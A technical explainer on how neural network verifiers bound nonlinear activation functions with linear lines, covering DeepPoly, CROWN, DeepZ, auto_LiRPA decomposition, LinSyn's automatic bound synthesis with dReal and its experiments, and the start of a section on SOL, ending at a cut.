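# Automatic synthesis of bound approximations for neural network verifiers

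## How verifiers bound nonlinear functions, and why experts write the bounds by hand

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given region. The verifiers that scale best enclose each of the network's nonlinear functions between two straight lines, called linear bounds, and use the lines in the proof in place of the function. Experts have derived most of these bounds by hand, one function at a time. Automatic bound synthesis aims to have a program find them instead.

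In these networks, each neuron computes an affine function of earlier neurons' values, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and then applies a nonlinear activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this literature is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier outputs one score per label and picks the label with the highest score.

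Most verification work concerns the robustness of classifiers to small changes in the input. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define a network as robust if it gives inputs a and b the same label whenever the distance between them is at most Δ. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so each pixel can vary within its own interval and the input region is a box.

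A network has too many possible inputs for a verifier to check them one by one. Even if each pixel can take only two values, there are 2^784 possible 784-pixel images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced the verifier DeepPoly). Exact algorithms scale badly, and the problem is NP-complete for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU (Shmuel and Katz, 2026, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reported that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. The paper's verifier, CROWN, which uses linear bounds, handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

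In exchange for that speed, the verifier sometimes fails to prove a true property. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains that such methods may fail to certify a robust input but never certify one that is not robust.

### Back-substitution on a small network

The first layer of an example from the DeepPoly paper shows how the lines work. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each range over [−1, 1]. The hidden layer computes x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, then applies ReLU to get x5 = max(0, x3) and x6 = max(0, x4). Let the output be y = x5 + x6, and suppose the verifier must prove that y never exceeds 3.5. The true maximum is 2, because y equals 2·x1 when x3 and x4 are both positive, and equals the positive one when only one is.

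The crudest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so x5 and x6 lie in [0, 2]. This gives y the interval [0, 4], and the proof fails. The interval calculation allows x5 and x6 to equal 2 at the same time, even though that would require x1 = 2, which is outside its range.

Linear bounds keep track of where the values came from. On the interval [−2, 2], ReLU satisfies 0 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ 0.5x + 1 (the derivation follows below). The verifier replaces each ReLU output with its upper line and then writes x3 and x4 in terms of the inputs:

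y = x5 + x6
≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1)
= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen in an interval calculation. The resulting upper bound of 3 is below 3.5, so the property holds. In fact, y also stays below 2.5, but these lines cannot prove it.

This procedure is called back-substitution. The sign of each coefficient determines which line the verifier uses. To bound x5 − x6 from above, it uses the upper line for x5 and the lower line for x6, because subtracting a smaller number gives a larger result. That gives x5 − x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 − 0 ≤ 2, which is exact in this case. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only inputs remain.

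The lines for a neuron depend on its input interval [l, u], the range within which its input is known to stay. The verifier therefore works through the layers from front to back, computing each neuron's interval by back-substitution before choosing its lines. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Errors also build up, because a loose line early in the network widens later intervals, and wider intervals force looser lines.

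### What makes a bound sound, and what makes it tight

Take a function σ, an input interval [l, u], a lower line ax + b and an upper line cx + d. The pair is sound if

ax + b ≤ σ(x) ≤ cx + d for every x in [l, u].

The lines may cross the curve outside the interval, so the best coefficients depend on l and u. An expert therefore writes a bound generator function, which takes l and u and returns a, b, c and d. For a function with several inputs, the lines become planes.

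Researchers who come from program analysis state the same requirement more generally, in the language of abstract interpretation. An abstract domain is the family of shapes that a verifier uses to describe sets of values, and an abstract transformer is the rule that maps the shape enclosing an operation's inputs to a shape enclosing its outputs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits a framework named AI² with the first use of these ideas on neural networks, with intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as the available shapes. The formal definition appears in work by Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Write γ(a) for the set of concrete values that a shape a describes. A transformer f# is sound for an operation f if, for every shape a and every set of values c,

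c ⊆ γ(a) implies f(c) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

A transformer is sound if every input within the input shape produces an output within the output shape. DeepPoly, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used verifiers of this type, gives each neuron numeric bounds l and u, along with lower and upper linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons. The whole analysis is sound if every transformer is sound, but if the rule for even one activation function is faulty, the verifier's proofs can't be trusted.

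Soundness alone is cheap. The bounds 0 ≤ sigmoid(x) ≤ 1 are sound on any interval and prove very little. The ideal bounds would give the narrowest range for the network's final output, but Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, explain that this measure involves every neuron at once and is impractical to compute. The usual practice is local: make the area under the upper line as small as possible and the area under the lower line as large as possible, subject to soundness. The area under cx + d between l and u is

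c(u² − l²)/2 + d(u − l),

which is linear in c and d. It is also equal to the width of the interval times the height of the line at the midpoint. So, by this measure, the tightest upper line is whichever sound line sits lowest at the midpoint.

### The standard bounds for ReLU

On an input interval [l, u], ReLU equals 0 if u ≤ 0 and x if l ≥ 0, so a verifier can represent it exactly in both cases. It needs an approximation only when l < 0 < u.

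A sound upper line must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u. The line through (l, 0) and (u, u) meets both requirements exactly, and because ReLU is convex, it lies above the function everywhere in between. Its equation is y = u(x − l)/(u − l).

A line αx through the origin is a sound lower bound for ReLU if α is between 0 and 1, since positive inputs require α ≤ 1 and negative inputs require α ≥ 0. The area between the line and ReLU is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 when u > −l and at α = 0 when u < −l. DeepPoly and CROWN both use this rule. Keeping both lower lines, 0 and x, would be tighter, but Singh and colleagues rule it out in the DeepPoly paper because the number of constraints could blow up as the analysis moves through the network.

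For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5x + 1. The area between ReLU and the lower line αx is 2 for every α from 0 to 1. In this tie, DeepPoly uses the line 0 and CROWN uses the line x.

A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus a sum of error terms. Each term is a multiple of an error symbol ε that can take any value in [−1, 1], and several neurons can share the same symbol. In the small network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so x3 = ε1 + ε2 exactly. The verifier DeepZ, described by Singh, Gehr and colleagues in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, must write the ReLU output as a multiple λ of its input plus a constant and one new error term. For a single neuron, this bounds the output between two parallel lines of slope λ.

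The best slope follows from a short calculation. With a lower line λx, the upper line must clear the point (u, u), which takes a vertical gap of (1 − λ)u, and the point (l, 0), which takes a gap of −λl. The first gap shrinks as λ grows and the second widens, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The gap there is −ul/(u − l), and the output becomes

λx + μ + με, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

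For l = −2 and u = 2, DeepZ's ReLU approximation is 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5ε, the band between 0.5x and 0.5x + 1. In general, the parallel lines enclose an area of −ul, while the two-line form encloses half of (u − l) times the smaller of u and −l. The two-line area is never larger. On [−1, 3], for instance, it is 2, while the parallel lines enclose 3. DeepZ uses the looser shape because zonotopes pass through affine operations exactly in a single forward sweep, with no back-substitution.

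On [−2, 2] all three choices enclose the same area, yet they lead to different conclusions about the output y = x5 + x6 of the small network, whose true range is [0, 2]:

| Bounds for ReLU on [−2, 2] | Lower line | Upper line | Area enclosed | Range proved for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0.5x + 1 | 4 | [0, 3] |
| CROWN | x | 0.5x + 1 | 4 | [−2, 3] |
| DeepZ | 0.5x | 0.5x + 1 | 4 | [−1, 3] |

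The ranking could change for a different output, such as one that subtracts the hidden neurons. Area is a reasonable guide for one neuron, but minimizing it at each neuron doesn't always give the tightest bounds for the network, so some verifiers then adjust the slopes by gradient descent.

### Why the derivation takes an expert

ReLU is the easy function. It has three cases, two of them exact, and every formula above is a ratio of l and u. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), already takes more care. It bends upward (is convex) for negative x and bends downward (is concave) for positive x. Zhang and colleagues split the work according to the signs of l and u:

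- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the interval. The chord between the endpoints is a sound lower line, and any tangent is a sound upper line.
- If u ≤ 0, the roles swap. The chord lies above and any tangent lies below.
- If l < 0 < u, neither argument works alone. The upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which has to satisfy (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d). If d falls beyond u, the chord takes over. The lower line is the mirror image.

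The equation for d has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. This introduces a risk that the ReLU formulas do not have. If the search stops slightly too far to the right, the slope there is slightly too small, and the line cuts through the curve it should bound. The implementer must ensure that the search never stops to the right of the exact d.

Very little of this carries over to other functions. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) states that DeepPoly's sigmoid rule requires an increasing function that is convex below zero and concave above zero. Swish, which is x times sigmoid(x), meets none of these conditions. It falls until about x = −1.28 and rises afterwards, and it is convex between roughly −2.4 and 2.4 and concave on either side. Sigmoid has three cases because the endpoints l and u can fall in its two curvature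 regions in three combinations. Swish has three regions and therefore six cases, and those with l and u in different regions need their own tangent conditions and fallbacks. GELU, which Paulsen and Wang give in the approximate form 0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))), has a similar shape and a more complicated formula. When they wrote, published bounds covered ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, the exponential and some operations inside LSTMs. Existing tools could not handle GELU as a single function, although experts have since written some bounds for it.

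LSTMs, a type of recurrent network common in language processing, multiply activations together, as in sigmoid(x)·tanh(y). Because these products have two inputs, their bounds are planes over a rectangle, and the case analysis involves four endpoints instead of two. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes bounding these operations as more challenging than anything in a feed-forward network.

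Changing the abstract domain also means deriving the bounds again. DeepZ cannot use CROWN's lines for sigmoid because DeepZ needs its two bounding lines to be parallel. The DeepZ paper derives a separate rule that gives both lines the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints, and it gives a separate argument that this choice minimises the area. Singh and colleagues call designing sound, scalable and precise abstract transformers the most difficult part of this kind of analysis.

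Each case also needs a proof. Singh, Sarita and colleagues write that researchers prove each new verifier sound with arduous pen-and-paper proofs, which confines the work to a small group of experts. Their tool, ProveSound, automates the checking, but someone still has to supply the bounds. The conditions to check can be subtle. When DeepPoly uses the lower line x for a ReLU with l < 0, it records l as the neuron's lower bound, even though ReLU never goes below 0. A lower bound of 0 would be correct, but the rest of the analysis relies on the interval containing every value the two lines allow, and the line x allows negative values.

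Expert effort also doesn't guarantee tight bounds. Paulsen and Wang cite later work on sigmoid and tanh, two of the most studied activation functions in the field, that nearly tripled the precision of the best earlier hand-made bounds just by using tighter lines.

### Decomposition, the general fallback

A new function needs no new derivation if it is a combination of functions that already have bounds. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, built the open-source library auto_LiRPA on this principle. They built it because each extension of linear bounds to a new network architecture had needed its own implementation, which they compared to coding gradients by hand before automatic differentiation.

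The library treats a network as a graph in which each node performs one operation. Every supported operation has a rule, which Xu and colleagues call an oracle function. Given the coefficients on a node's output, the rule returns coefficients on the node's inputs plus a constant. Rules for affine operations, nonlinear functions of one input, and nonlinear functions of two inputs, such as multiplication, cover most of what networks do. The library starts at the output and works backward, applying a node's rule after it has processed every node that depends on it. Xu and colleagues prove that the final bounds are sound if every rule is sound.

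Nothing in this scheme requires a node to be a whole activation function, so a user can feed in Swish as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication. Paulsen and Wang work through the interval [−1.5, 5.5]. The library first bounds the sigmoid, which here falls under the mixed case:

0.11x + 0.35 ≤ sigmoid(x) ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.

It then has to bound a product y·z, where y is x itself, in [−1.5, 5.5], and z is the sigmoid's value, in [0.18, 0.99]. Bounds for a product come from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. Since y + 1.5 ≥ 0 and z − 0.18 ≥ 0, their product is at least zero, and expanding it gives

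yz ≥ 0.18y − 1.5z + 0.27.

The same step with y + 1.5 and 0.99 − z gives

yz ≤ 0.99y − 1.5z + 1.485.

Now z has to go. Its coefficient is negative in both lines, so the lower bound takes the sigmoid's upper line and the upper bound takes its lower line, exactly as in back-substitution. With y = x, the result is

−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96,

which are the lines that Paulsen and Wang report for auto_LiRPA. With the coefficients rounded like this, neither line is quite sound. At x = −1.5 Swish is about −0.2736, while the lower line sits at −0.27 and the upper line at −0.2775, each on the wrong side by less than 0.004. Working verifiers have to guard against this sort of slip. DeepZ, for example, rounds its lower coefficients down and its upper coefficients up.

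The upper line is almost identical to the chord between the endpoints, which is the tightest sound choice here. The lower line is much looser. At x = 5.5 it is at −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48. Swish never drops below about −0.28, so even a flat line at −0.28 would be tighter over nearly the whole interval. The tightest lower line by area is roughly 1.06x − 0.37, which touches the curve near x = 1.66 and again at the right endpoint. The area between it and the curve is about 1.7, compared with about 19.6 for the line from decomposition.

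The cause is the multiplication step. The product rule receives only the intervals for y and z, so its bounds must hold for every pair (y, z) in the rectangle. That includes y = 5.5 with z = 0.18, and y = −1.5 with z = 0.99, although neither pair can occur. Since z is the sigmoid of y, a large y always comes with a z near 1. The rule's lower plane passes through those two impossible corners, and at the corner where Swish really ends, y = 5.5 and z = 0.99, it lies about 5.7 below the true product. The rule has a second lower plane that is exact at that corner, but after substitution it becomes 1.595x − 3.52 and lies about 5.6 too low at the left end. Switching planes therefore mostly moves the error from one side to the other.

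The sigmoid's own slack loosens the result further. At x = 5.5 its upper line reaches 1.72, though no sigmoid exceeds 1, and this lowers the final lower bound by about another 1.1. The bounds on a function with a longer formula loosen at each nonlinear step. For GELU, these steps are a cube, a tanh and a product, and each may again treat related quantities as independent.

Decomposition therefore gives almost any function a sound bound without expert effort, but the bound may be too loose to prove much. This was still generally true in 2026. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how this family of verifiers relaxes a fixed library of primitive operators and composes the results, and has no single relaxation for a nonlinear function that couples several variables.

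## LinSyn: computing new bounds for every neuron during verification

Decomposition loses precision because it bounds the parts of a function separately. LinSyn, which Paulsen and Wang presented in 2022, bounds the function as a whole. It takes the function's formula and an input interval [l, u], and returns a sound lower line and a sound upper line for that interval. The synthesis is online, meaning that whenever the verifier reaches a neuron that needs bounds, it calls LinSyn for a new pair of lines and then continues back-substitution. LinSyn is implemented as a module of about 1,200 lines of Python inside auto_LiRPA and replaces the library's own rules for the activation function.

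Finding the tightest sound line in one step is hard because its coefficients must keep it on the correct side of the curve for every x in the interval. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) built solvers for this kind of problem in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*. Such methods could in principle produce the bounds directly, but Paulsen and Wang found them very slow. LinSyn instead uses fast numerical methods to propose a line that is tight and almost sound, so that a solver only has to check it, with x as the sole unknown. *DiffRNN* (2020), an earlier tool that Paulsen and Wang helped write, had already used the same solver, dReal, to confirm linear bounds for recurrent networks.

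### Proposing a line with a linear program

Soundness puts one constraint on the line for every x in the interval, which makes infinitely many. LinSyn keeps a finite number of them. It picks a set S of evenly spaced sample points and, for the upper line cx + d, solves this problem:

minimise c(u² − l²)/2 + d(u − l)
subject to cs + d ≥ σ(s) for every s in S.

The first expression is the area under the line. It and the constraints are linear in c and d, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. LinSyn uses the commercial solver Gurobi. The lower line comes from the mirror-image problem.

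The same method works for functions of several inputs. The line becomes a plane c₁x₁ + … + c_d·x_d + c_{d+1} over a box. The volume under the plane is the size of the box times the plane's height at the box's centre, so it is still linear in the coefficients. Because the samples now form a grid, using 50 points per axis raises the number of constraints from 50 for a sigmoid to 2,500 for a product of two LSTM activations.

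Earlier work had already combined sampling with a linear program. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* did so for the products inside LSTMs, and others did so for rotations and similar changes to images. Each of those methods handled a fixed function, while LinSyn accepts any function it can evaluate. Paulsen and Wang also tried minimising the volume between the plane and the function. The results were almost identical, as one would expect, because this volume differs only by a constant from the one LinSyn normally minimises.

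### The sigmoid on [−1, 3.5]

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the method with an upper line for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], using the samples −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. Their printed numbers contain errors, so the calculation below starts from scratch.

The area under the line is (3.5² − 1²)/2 · c + 4.5d = 5.625c + 4.5d. (The paper has 6.625c.) The sigmoid's values at the four samples give the constraints

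−c + d ≥ 0.2689
0.25c + d ≥ 0.5622
1.5c + d ≥ 0.8176
2.75c + d ≥ 0.9399.

The line with the smallest area is the one with the lowest value at the midpoint, x = 1.25, that is on or above all four points. The midpoint lies between the samples at 0.25 and 1.5, and the line through those two points is also on or above the other two, so the optimum is 0.2043x + 0.5111.

The paper gives 0.104x + 0.649 instead. That line violates two of the program's constraints. At x = 1.5 it equals 0.805, below the sigmoid's 0.818, and at x = 2.75 it is slightly too low. Its area is also larger than the correct optimum's. The error in the objective can't be the cause, because the optimum is the same with 6.625 in place of 5.625.

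The candidate line meets the sigmoid at 0.25 and 1.5, and the sigmoid is above it between those points. The gap is largest where the two slopes are equal, at x ≈ 0.914. There the sigmoid is 0.7137 and the line is 0.6978, so the line is too low to be a sound upper bound by about 0.016. Raising it by that amount gives a sound line, 0.2043x + 0.5271.

A sound upper line can't be lower than the sigmoid at the midpoint, 1.25, so the best possible line touches the curve there. The tangent at 1.25 does this and never falls below the sigmoid on the interval.

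| Upper line on [−1, 3.5] | Height at 1.25 | Area under the line | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program: 0.204x + 0.511 | 0.7665 | 3.449 | No |
| After the shift: 0.204x + 0.527 | 0.7825 | 3.521 | Yes |
| Tangent at the midpoint: 0.173x + 0.561 | 0.7773 | 3.498 | Yes |

The shifted line leaves about 0.023 more area between itself and the curve than the tangent does. The tangent leaves 0.281, so LinSyn's line is about 8% looser. The slope from the four samples is a little too steep, and the shift doesn't correct it because it only moves the line up or down.

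Adding a sample at the midpoint doesn't fix this by itself. With samples at −1, 0.125, 1.25, 2.375 and 3.5, every line that passes through the sigmoid's value at 1.25 with a slope between about 0.122 and 0.219 satisfies the constraints with the same area. The tangent, with slope 0.173, is therefore only one of many equally good solutions to the program. The usual algorithms return the line with the smallest or the largest slope, which must then be shifted by 0.014 or 0.011 respectively. Both shifted lines are looser than the bound from four samples.

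Using many samples limits the violation, which is how far the curve rises above the candidate line. Between two neighbouring samples a distance h apart, a curve rises above its chord by at most Mh²/8, where M is the largest size of its second derivative. Both ends of the chord lie on or below the candidate line, so the violation can't exceed that amount. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.096. With 100 evenly spaced samples that include both endpoints, the violation on [−1, 3.5] is at most about 0.000025. Paulsen and Wang don't guarantee how close the final line is to the tightest one. Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023) point out in *SOL* that earlier methods for arbitrary functions lack such a guarantee.

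### Estimating how far to shift

In the example, calculus located the worst violation. LinSyn has to find it numerically for a function it knows nothing about. It defines

v(x) = cx + d − σ(x),

which is negative wherever the upper line is below the curve, and looks for the smallest value of v on the interval, v_l. Adding −v_l to the line makes it just touch the curve.

The search uses L-BFGS-B, a standard algorithm that follows derivatives downhill from a starting point while keeping the variables within given limits. LinSyn evaluates v at evenly spaced points and starts from the one where v is lowest. According to Paulsen and Wang, the estimated minimum is typically within 10⁻⁸ of the true minimum.

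A search that only moves downhill can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. Paulsen and Wang argue that this is rarely a problem because activation functions, and so v, don't have many local minima. Even the sigmoid example has two, though. The true minimum is at 0.914, where v is −0.016, and the other is at the left endpoint, −1, where v is +0.038. A search starting anywhere between −1 and about −0.914 would end at the left endpoint, and the estimate would wrongly imply that the line could move down. The choice of starting point prevents this here, because 0.25 and 1.5 have the lowest v of the four samples and both lead to 0.914.

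A wrong estimate would only increase the number of checks, without making the final line unsound, because dReal must confirm the line before LinSyn accepts it. LinSyn subtracts a small margin from v_l and passes the shifted line to dReal. If dReal can't confirm the line, LinSyn lowers v_l by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again until a check succeeds. If the search had ended at −1 in the example, the line would have needed to rise by 0.054 in steps of 10⁻⁶, which would take about 54,000 calls to dReal instead of one.

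### What dReal proves

dReal is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution, in this case a formula over the real numbers. To check the upper line, LinSyn has dReal search for a counterexample, an x in [l, u] at which the line is below the curve. If there is none, the line is sound.

For formulas with functions such as the exponential, exact answers are often out of reach. If the formulas may include the sine, no algorithm can decide all of them. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, got around this by changing what counts as a correct answer. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two results:

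- "unsat": the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": a slightly relaxed version of the formula has a solution. For example, relaxing x = 0 gives |x| ≤ δ.

When both descriptions are true, the solver may return either. Gao and colleagues proved that, with this freedom, an algorithm can always answer if each variable has a bounded range. Computable functions on a bounded region are continuous, so a grid can be made fine enough that each function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. The algorithm evaluates the formula at every grid point, to within δ/8. If some grid point comes within δ/2 of satisfying the formula, the relaxed formula has a solution. If none does, the original formula has no solution anywhere in the region, because the functions change too little between grid points to reach one. The problem is NP-complete for formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials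 and sines, and a practical solver needs a faster method than checking every grid point.

LinSyn accepts a line only when dReal returns "unsat", which the dReal website describes as exact, with no numerical approximation. A "δ-sat" false alarm leads to a slightly larger shift. So the choice of δ affects how tight the line is and how long the check takes, but not soundness.

If LinSyn raised the line by exactly the worst violation, the line would be sound but would touch the curve. The relaxed search for a counterexample accepts any distance up to δ between the two, so dReal could still return "δ-sat". LinSyn therefore adds a margin of 2δ, plus 10⁻⁶ to allow for error in the L-BFGS-B estimate. Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷, which makes the total margin 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and adds about 0.000005 to the area in the sigmoid example. With dReal's default δ of 0.001, the margin would add 0.009, more than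 a third of the excess area already caused by the line's slope.

dReal's search works by interval arithmetic, which computes a range that is certain to contain a function's values on an interval. In the sigmoid example, the shifted line takes values in [0.323, 1.242] on [−1, 3.5] and the sigmoid takes values in [0.269, 0.971]. Their difference lies somewhere in [−0.648, 0.973]. This range includes negative numbers, so the solver can't yet rule out a counterexample, and it splits the interval. On [2.375, 3.5] the line is at least 1.012 and the sigmoid at most 0.971, so that piece contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. It keeps splitting the rest until it has discarded everything, or until it reaches a piece so small that it returns "δ-sat". dReal also trims pieces without splitting them, and Gao and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as trimming never removes a true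 solution.

Most of the effort goes into the region around the touching point, 0.914. Far from it, the line clears the curve by a wide margin, so large pieces suffice. Near it, the clearance is about a millionth, and plain interval arithmetic needs pieces only a few millionths wide. A smaller margin would make the line tighter but require even narrower pieces, and δ controls this trade-off.

An "unsat" answer is exact only if the solver's arithmetic is correct. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) reports that, while building dReal, its developers found serious errors in the exponential and trigonometric functions of a standard C library shipped with a then-current version of Ubuntu. The errors occurred in certain rounding modes. They are relevant here because computing a sigmoid requires an exponential. dReal can write a proof of an "unsat" answer for a separate program to check,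 although that program may not finish.

### Nine networks

Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on nine networks, three for each of three datasets. Three small convolutional networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST and need bounds at 2,608 neurons each. Three larger ones classify colour photographs from CIFAR and need bounds at 5,376 neurons each. The other three are LSTMs that label sentences from SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative, with 384 neurons for each word.

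The tests use the activation functions Swish, GELU, hard tanh and log-log. Hard tanh is min(1, max(x, −1)), and log-log is 1 − e^(−e^x), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In the LSTMs, these functions replace either the sigmoid or the tanh.

For each network, the researchers drew 100 test inputs, discarded those it misclassified, and tried to prove that the label of each remaining input could not change. Each pixel could vary by 8/255 of its full range for MNIST and by 1/255 for CIFAR. For SST-2, each number in the vector representing the first word could vary by 0.04. The researchers compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA's default decomposition. Both tools could use up to six threads on one desktop processor.

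| Network | auto_LiRPA: certified fraction | auto_LiRPA: time (s) | LinSyn: certified fraction | LinSyn: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 | 15 | 0.76 | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 359 | 0.72 | 814 |
| MNIST, log-log | 0.00 | 38 | 0.24 | 867 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.03 | 69 | 0.35 | 1,077 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 | 1,217 | 0.31 | 1,163 |
| CIFAR, log-log | 0.59 | 98 | 0.69 | 717 |
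| SST-2 LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 0.93 | 37 | 0.91 | 1,074 |
| SST-2 LSTM, hard tanh | – | – | 0.64 | 2,300 |
| SST-2 LSTM, log-log | 0.16 | 1,072 | 0.82 | 2,859 |

auto_LiRPA had no rule for a general maximum, so it has no result for hard tanh. In seven of the other eight comparisons LinSyn certified more inputs. For GELU on MNIST the fraction went from almost nothing to nearly three quarters. The intervals that LinSyn proved for the networks' outputs were often two to five times narrower.

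LinSyn's 0.24 on the MNIST log-log network may mean that its bounds are still loose or that the network really does change its label on many of the perturbed images, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The samples are also small, with at most 100 inputs each, so the gap between 0.59 and 0.69 comes to about ten images. The gaps for GELU and Swish are much too large to be due to chance.

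The LSTM with sigmoid and tanh is the exception. Paulsen and Wang attribute this to the functions it contains, sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) and x·sigmoid(y). The factors in each product depend on separate variables, unlike those of Swish, so every combination of their values can occur and decomposition loses little precision.

That explanation can't be complete, because the log-log LSTM also multiplies functions of separate variables, and there LinSyn went from 0.16 to 0.82. The difference probably comes from how the factors themselves are bounded. auto_LiRPA has hand-made rules for sigmoid and tanh, but has to build log-log from two exponentials, one inside the other. On [−2, 2], even the best lines for each exponential enclose an area of about 3.0 once the verifier combines them, while the tightest lines for log-log as a whole enclose about 0.55. So LinSyn helps when the activation function is a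 composition for which the library has no rule, or when the factors of a product share a variable, and neither is true of the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh.

The experiment also included POPQORN, a 2019 verifier built for LSTMs. POPQORN finds its planes for the same two products by gradient descent, which is slow. On the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh, it certified 0.93 of the inputs in 1,517 seconds, against 0.90 for LinSyn in 1,074. (The comparison with auto_LiRPA gives 0.91 for LinSyn on this network, a difference of about one input sentence.) LinSyn therefore roughly matched a specialised tool in less time, although nothing in it is specific to LSTMs. auto_LiRPA matched both in 37 seconds, so neither kind of optimisation was worth the extra time on this network.

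### What the method costs

To produce each line, LinSyn solves a linear program, runs L-BFGS-B and calls dReal at least once. Paulsen and Wang say this typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. That is fast for a proof but slow for a verifier, which can compute the lines for ReLU with a few arithmetic operations. One MNIST image requires 2,608 pairs, and therefore at least 5,216 calls to dReal.

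LinSyn was slightly faster than auto_LiRPA for GELU on CIFAR, but it took 53 times as long for Swish on MNIST and 29 times as long for the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh, although the paper describes the two tools' speeds as comparable. The ratio varies because auto_LiRPA bounds each elementary operation in turn, so it slows down as the function's formula gets longer, while LinSyn does the same steps for every function. LinSyn's times on the six image networks were all between 717 and 1,163 seconds.

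When the verifier moves to a second image, the neurons' input intervals change slightly, and LinSyn computes the bounds for every neuron again from scratch. Paulsen and Wang later developed an offline method that does the slow part once, before verification.

LinSyn also can't accept every function. Sampling and L-BFGS-B only need to compute σ(x) at given points, so they can treat the function as a black box, but dReal needs the formula. Its programming interface takes a symbolic expression and converts it for a library that does the interval arithmetic. If the formula contains an operation that dReal lacks, someone has to write a rule that turns an interval of inputs into an interval guaranteed to contain the outputs. Paulsen and Wang point out that such a rule exists for every computable function and that none of the activation functions they looked at needed a new one.

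A proof covers a real network only if the network computes the formula that dReal checked. LinSyn bounded the tanh approximation of GELU, but PyTorch's standard GELU uses the error function, as a forum thread titled *GELU Pytorch formula?* explains. At x = 1 the two versions differ by about 0.00015. That is tiny for most purposes but more than 100 times LinSyn's safety margin, so a line that dReal has confirmed for one version can be unsound for the other.

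The comparison with auto_LiRPA is also out of date. Paulsen and Wang measured LinSyn against the library's default method as it stood in 2020 or 2021. The library's current documentation lists bounds tightened by optimisation and a method called GenBaB that splits general nonlinear functions into cases. Both address the looseness that gave LinSyn its advantage, so the current library would probably do better than 0.01 on the MNIST GELU network, but it would take a new run to find out how much better. Paulsen and Wang have published their code with scripts that reproduce both comparisons. LinSyn would need changes to benefit from the same kind of optimisation, because it returns a single line for each side of the function and leaves the verifier no slope to adjust.

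## SOL: sampling with a guarantee of near-optimal tightness

SOL, which Biktairov and Deshmukh presented in 2023, guarantees tightness, which LinSyn does not. The user picks a tolerance ε, and the area between the line and the curve exceeds the smallest possible area by at most ε. Instead of an SMT solver, SOL uses a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how steep the function can be.

### What "optimal" means for one bound

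Take a function f of d variables on a bounded convex region R, usually a box, and an upper bound a·x + b, where a is a vector of d slopes. The bound is optimal if it is sound and the volume between it and f is as small as possible. As with LinSyn's planes, that comes down to making the bound as low as possible at the centre of R, x_c. The task is therefore to

minimise a·x_c + b
subject to a·x + b ≥ f(x) for every x in R.

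This is a linear program with d + 1 unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Lower bounds come from solving the same problem for −f.

Biktairov and Deshmukh describe its solutions using the upper convex hull of f, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below f. With one variable, the hull has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph. A line stays on or above f exactly when it stays on or above the hull, so no sound line can pass below the hull at the region's centre x_c. Because the hull is concave, some line touches it at x_c without going below it anywhere. A sound bound is therefore optimal if and only if it meets the hull at x_c.

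Sampling is unnecessary when f is concave or convex on R. If f is concave, the hull is f itself and the tangent at the centre is optimal. If f is convex, the bound only has to hold at the corners of R, so finding it is an ordinary linear program with 2^d constraints. SOL's sampling is for regions where f is neither, as with the sigmoid on any interval that contains zero in its interior.

### How far the curve can rise between two samples

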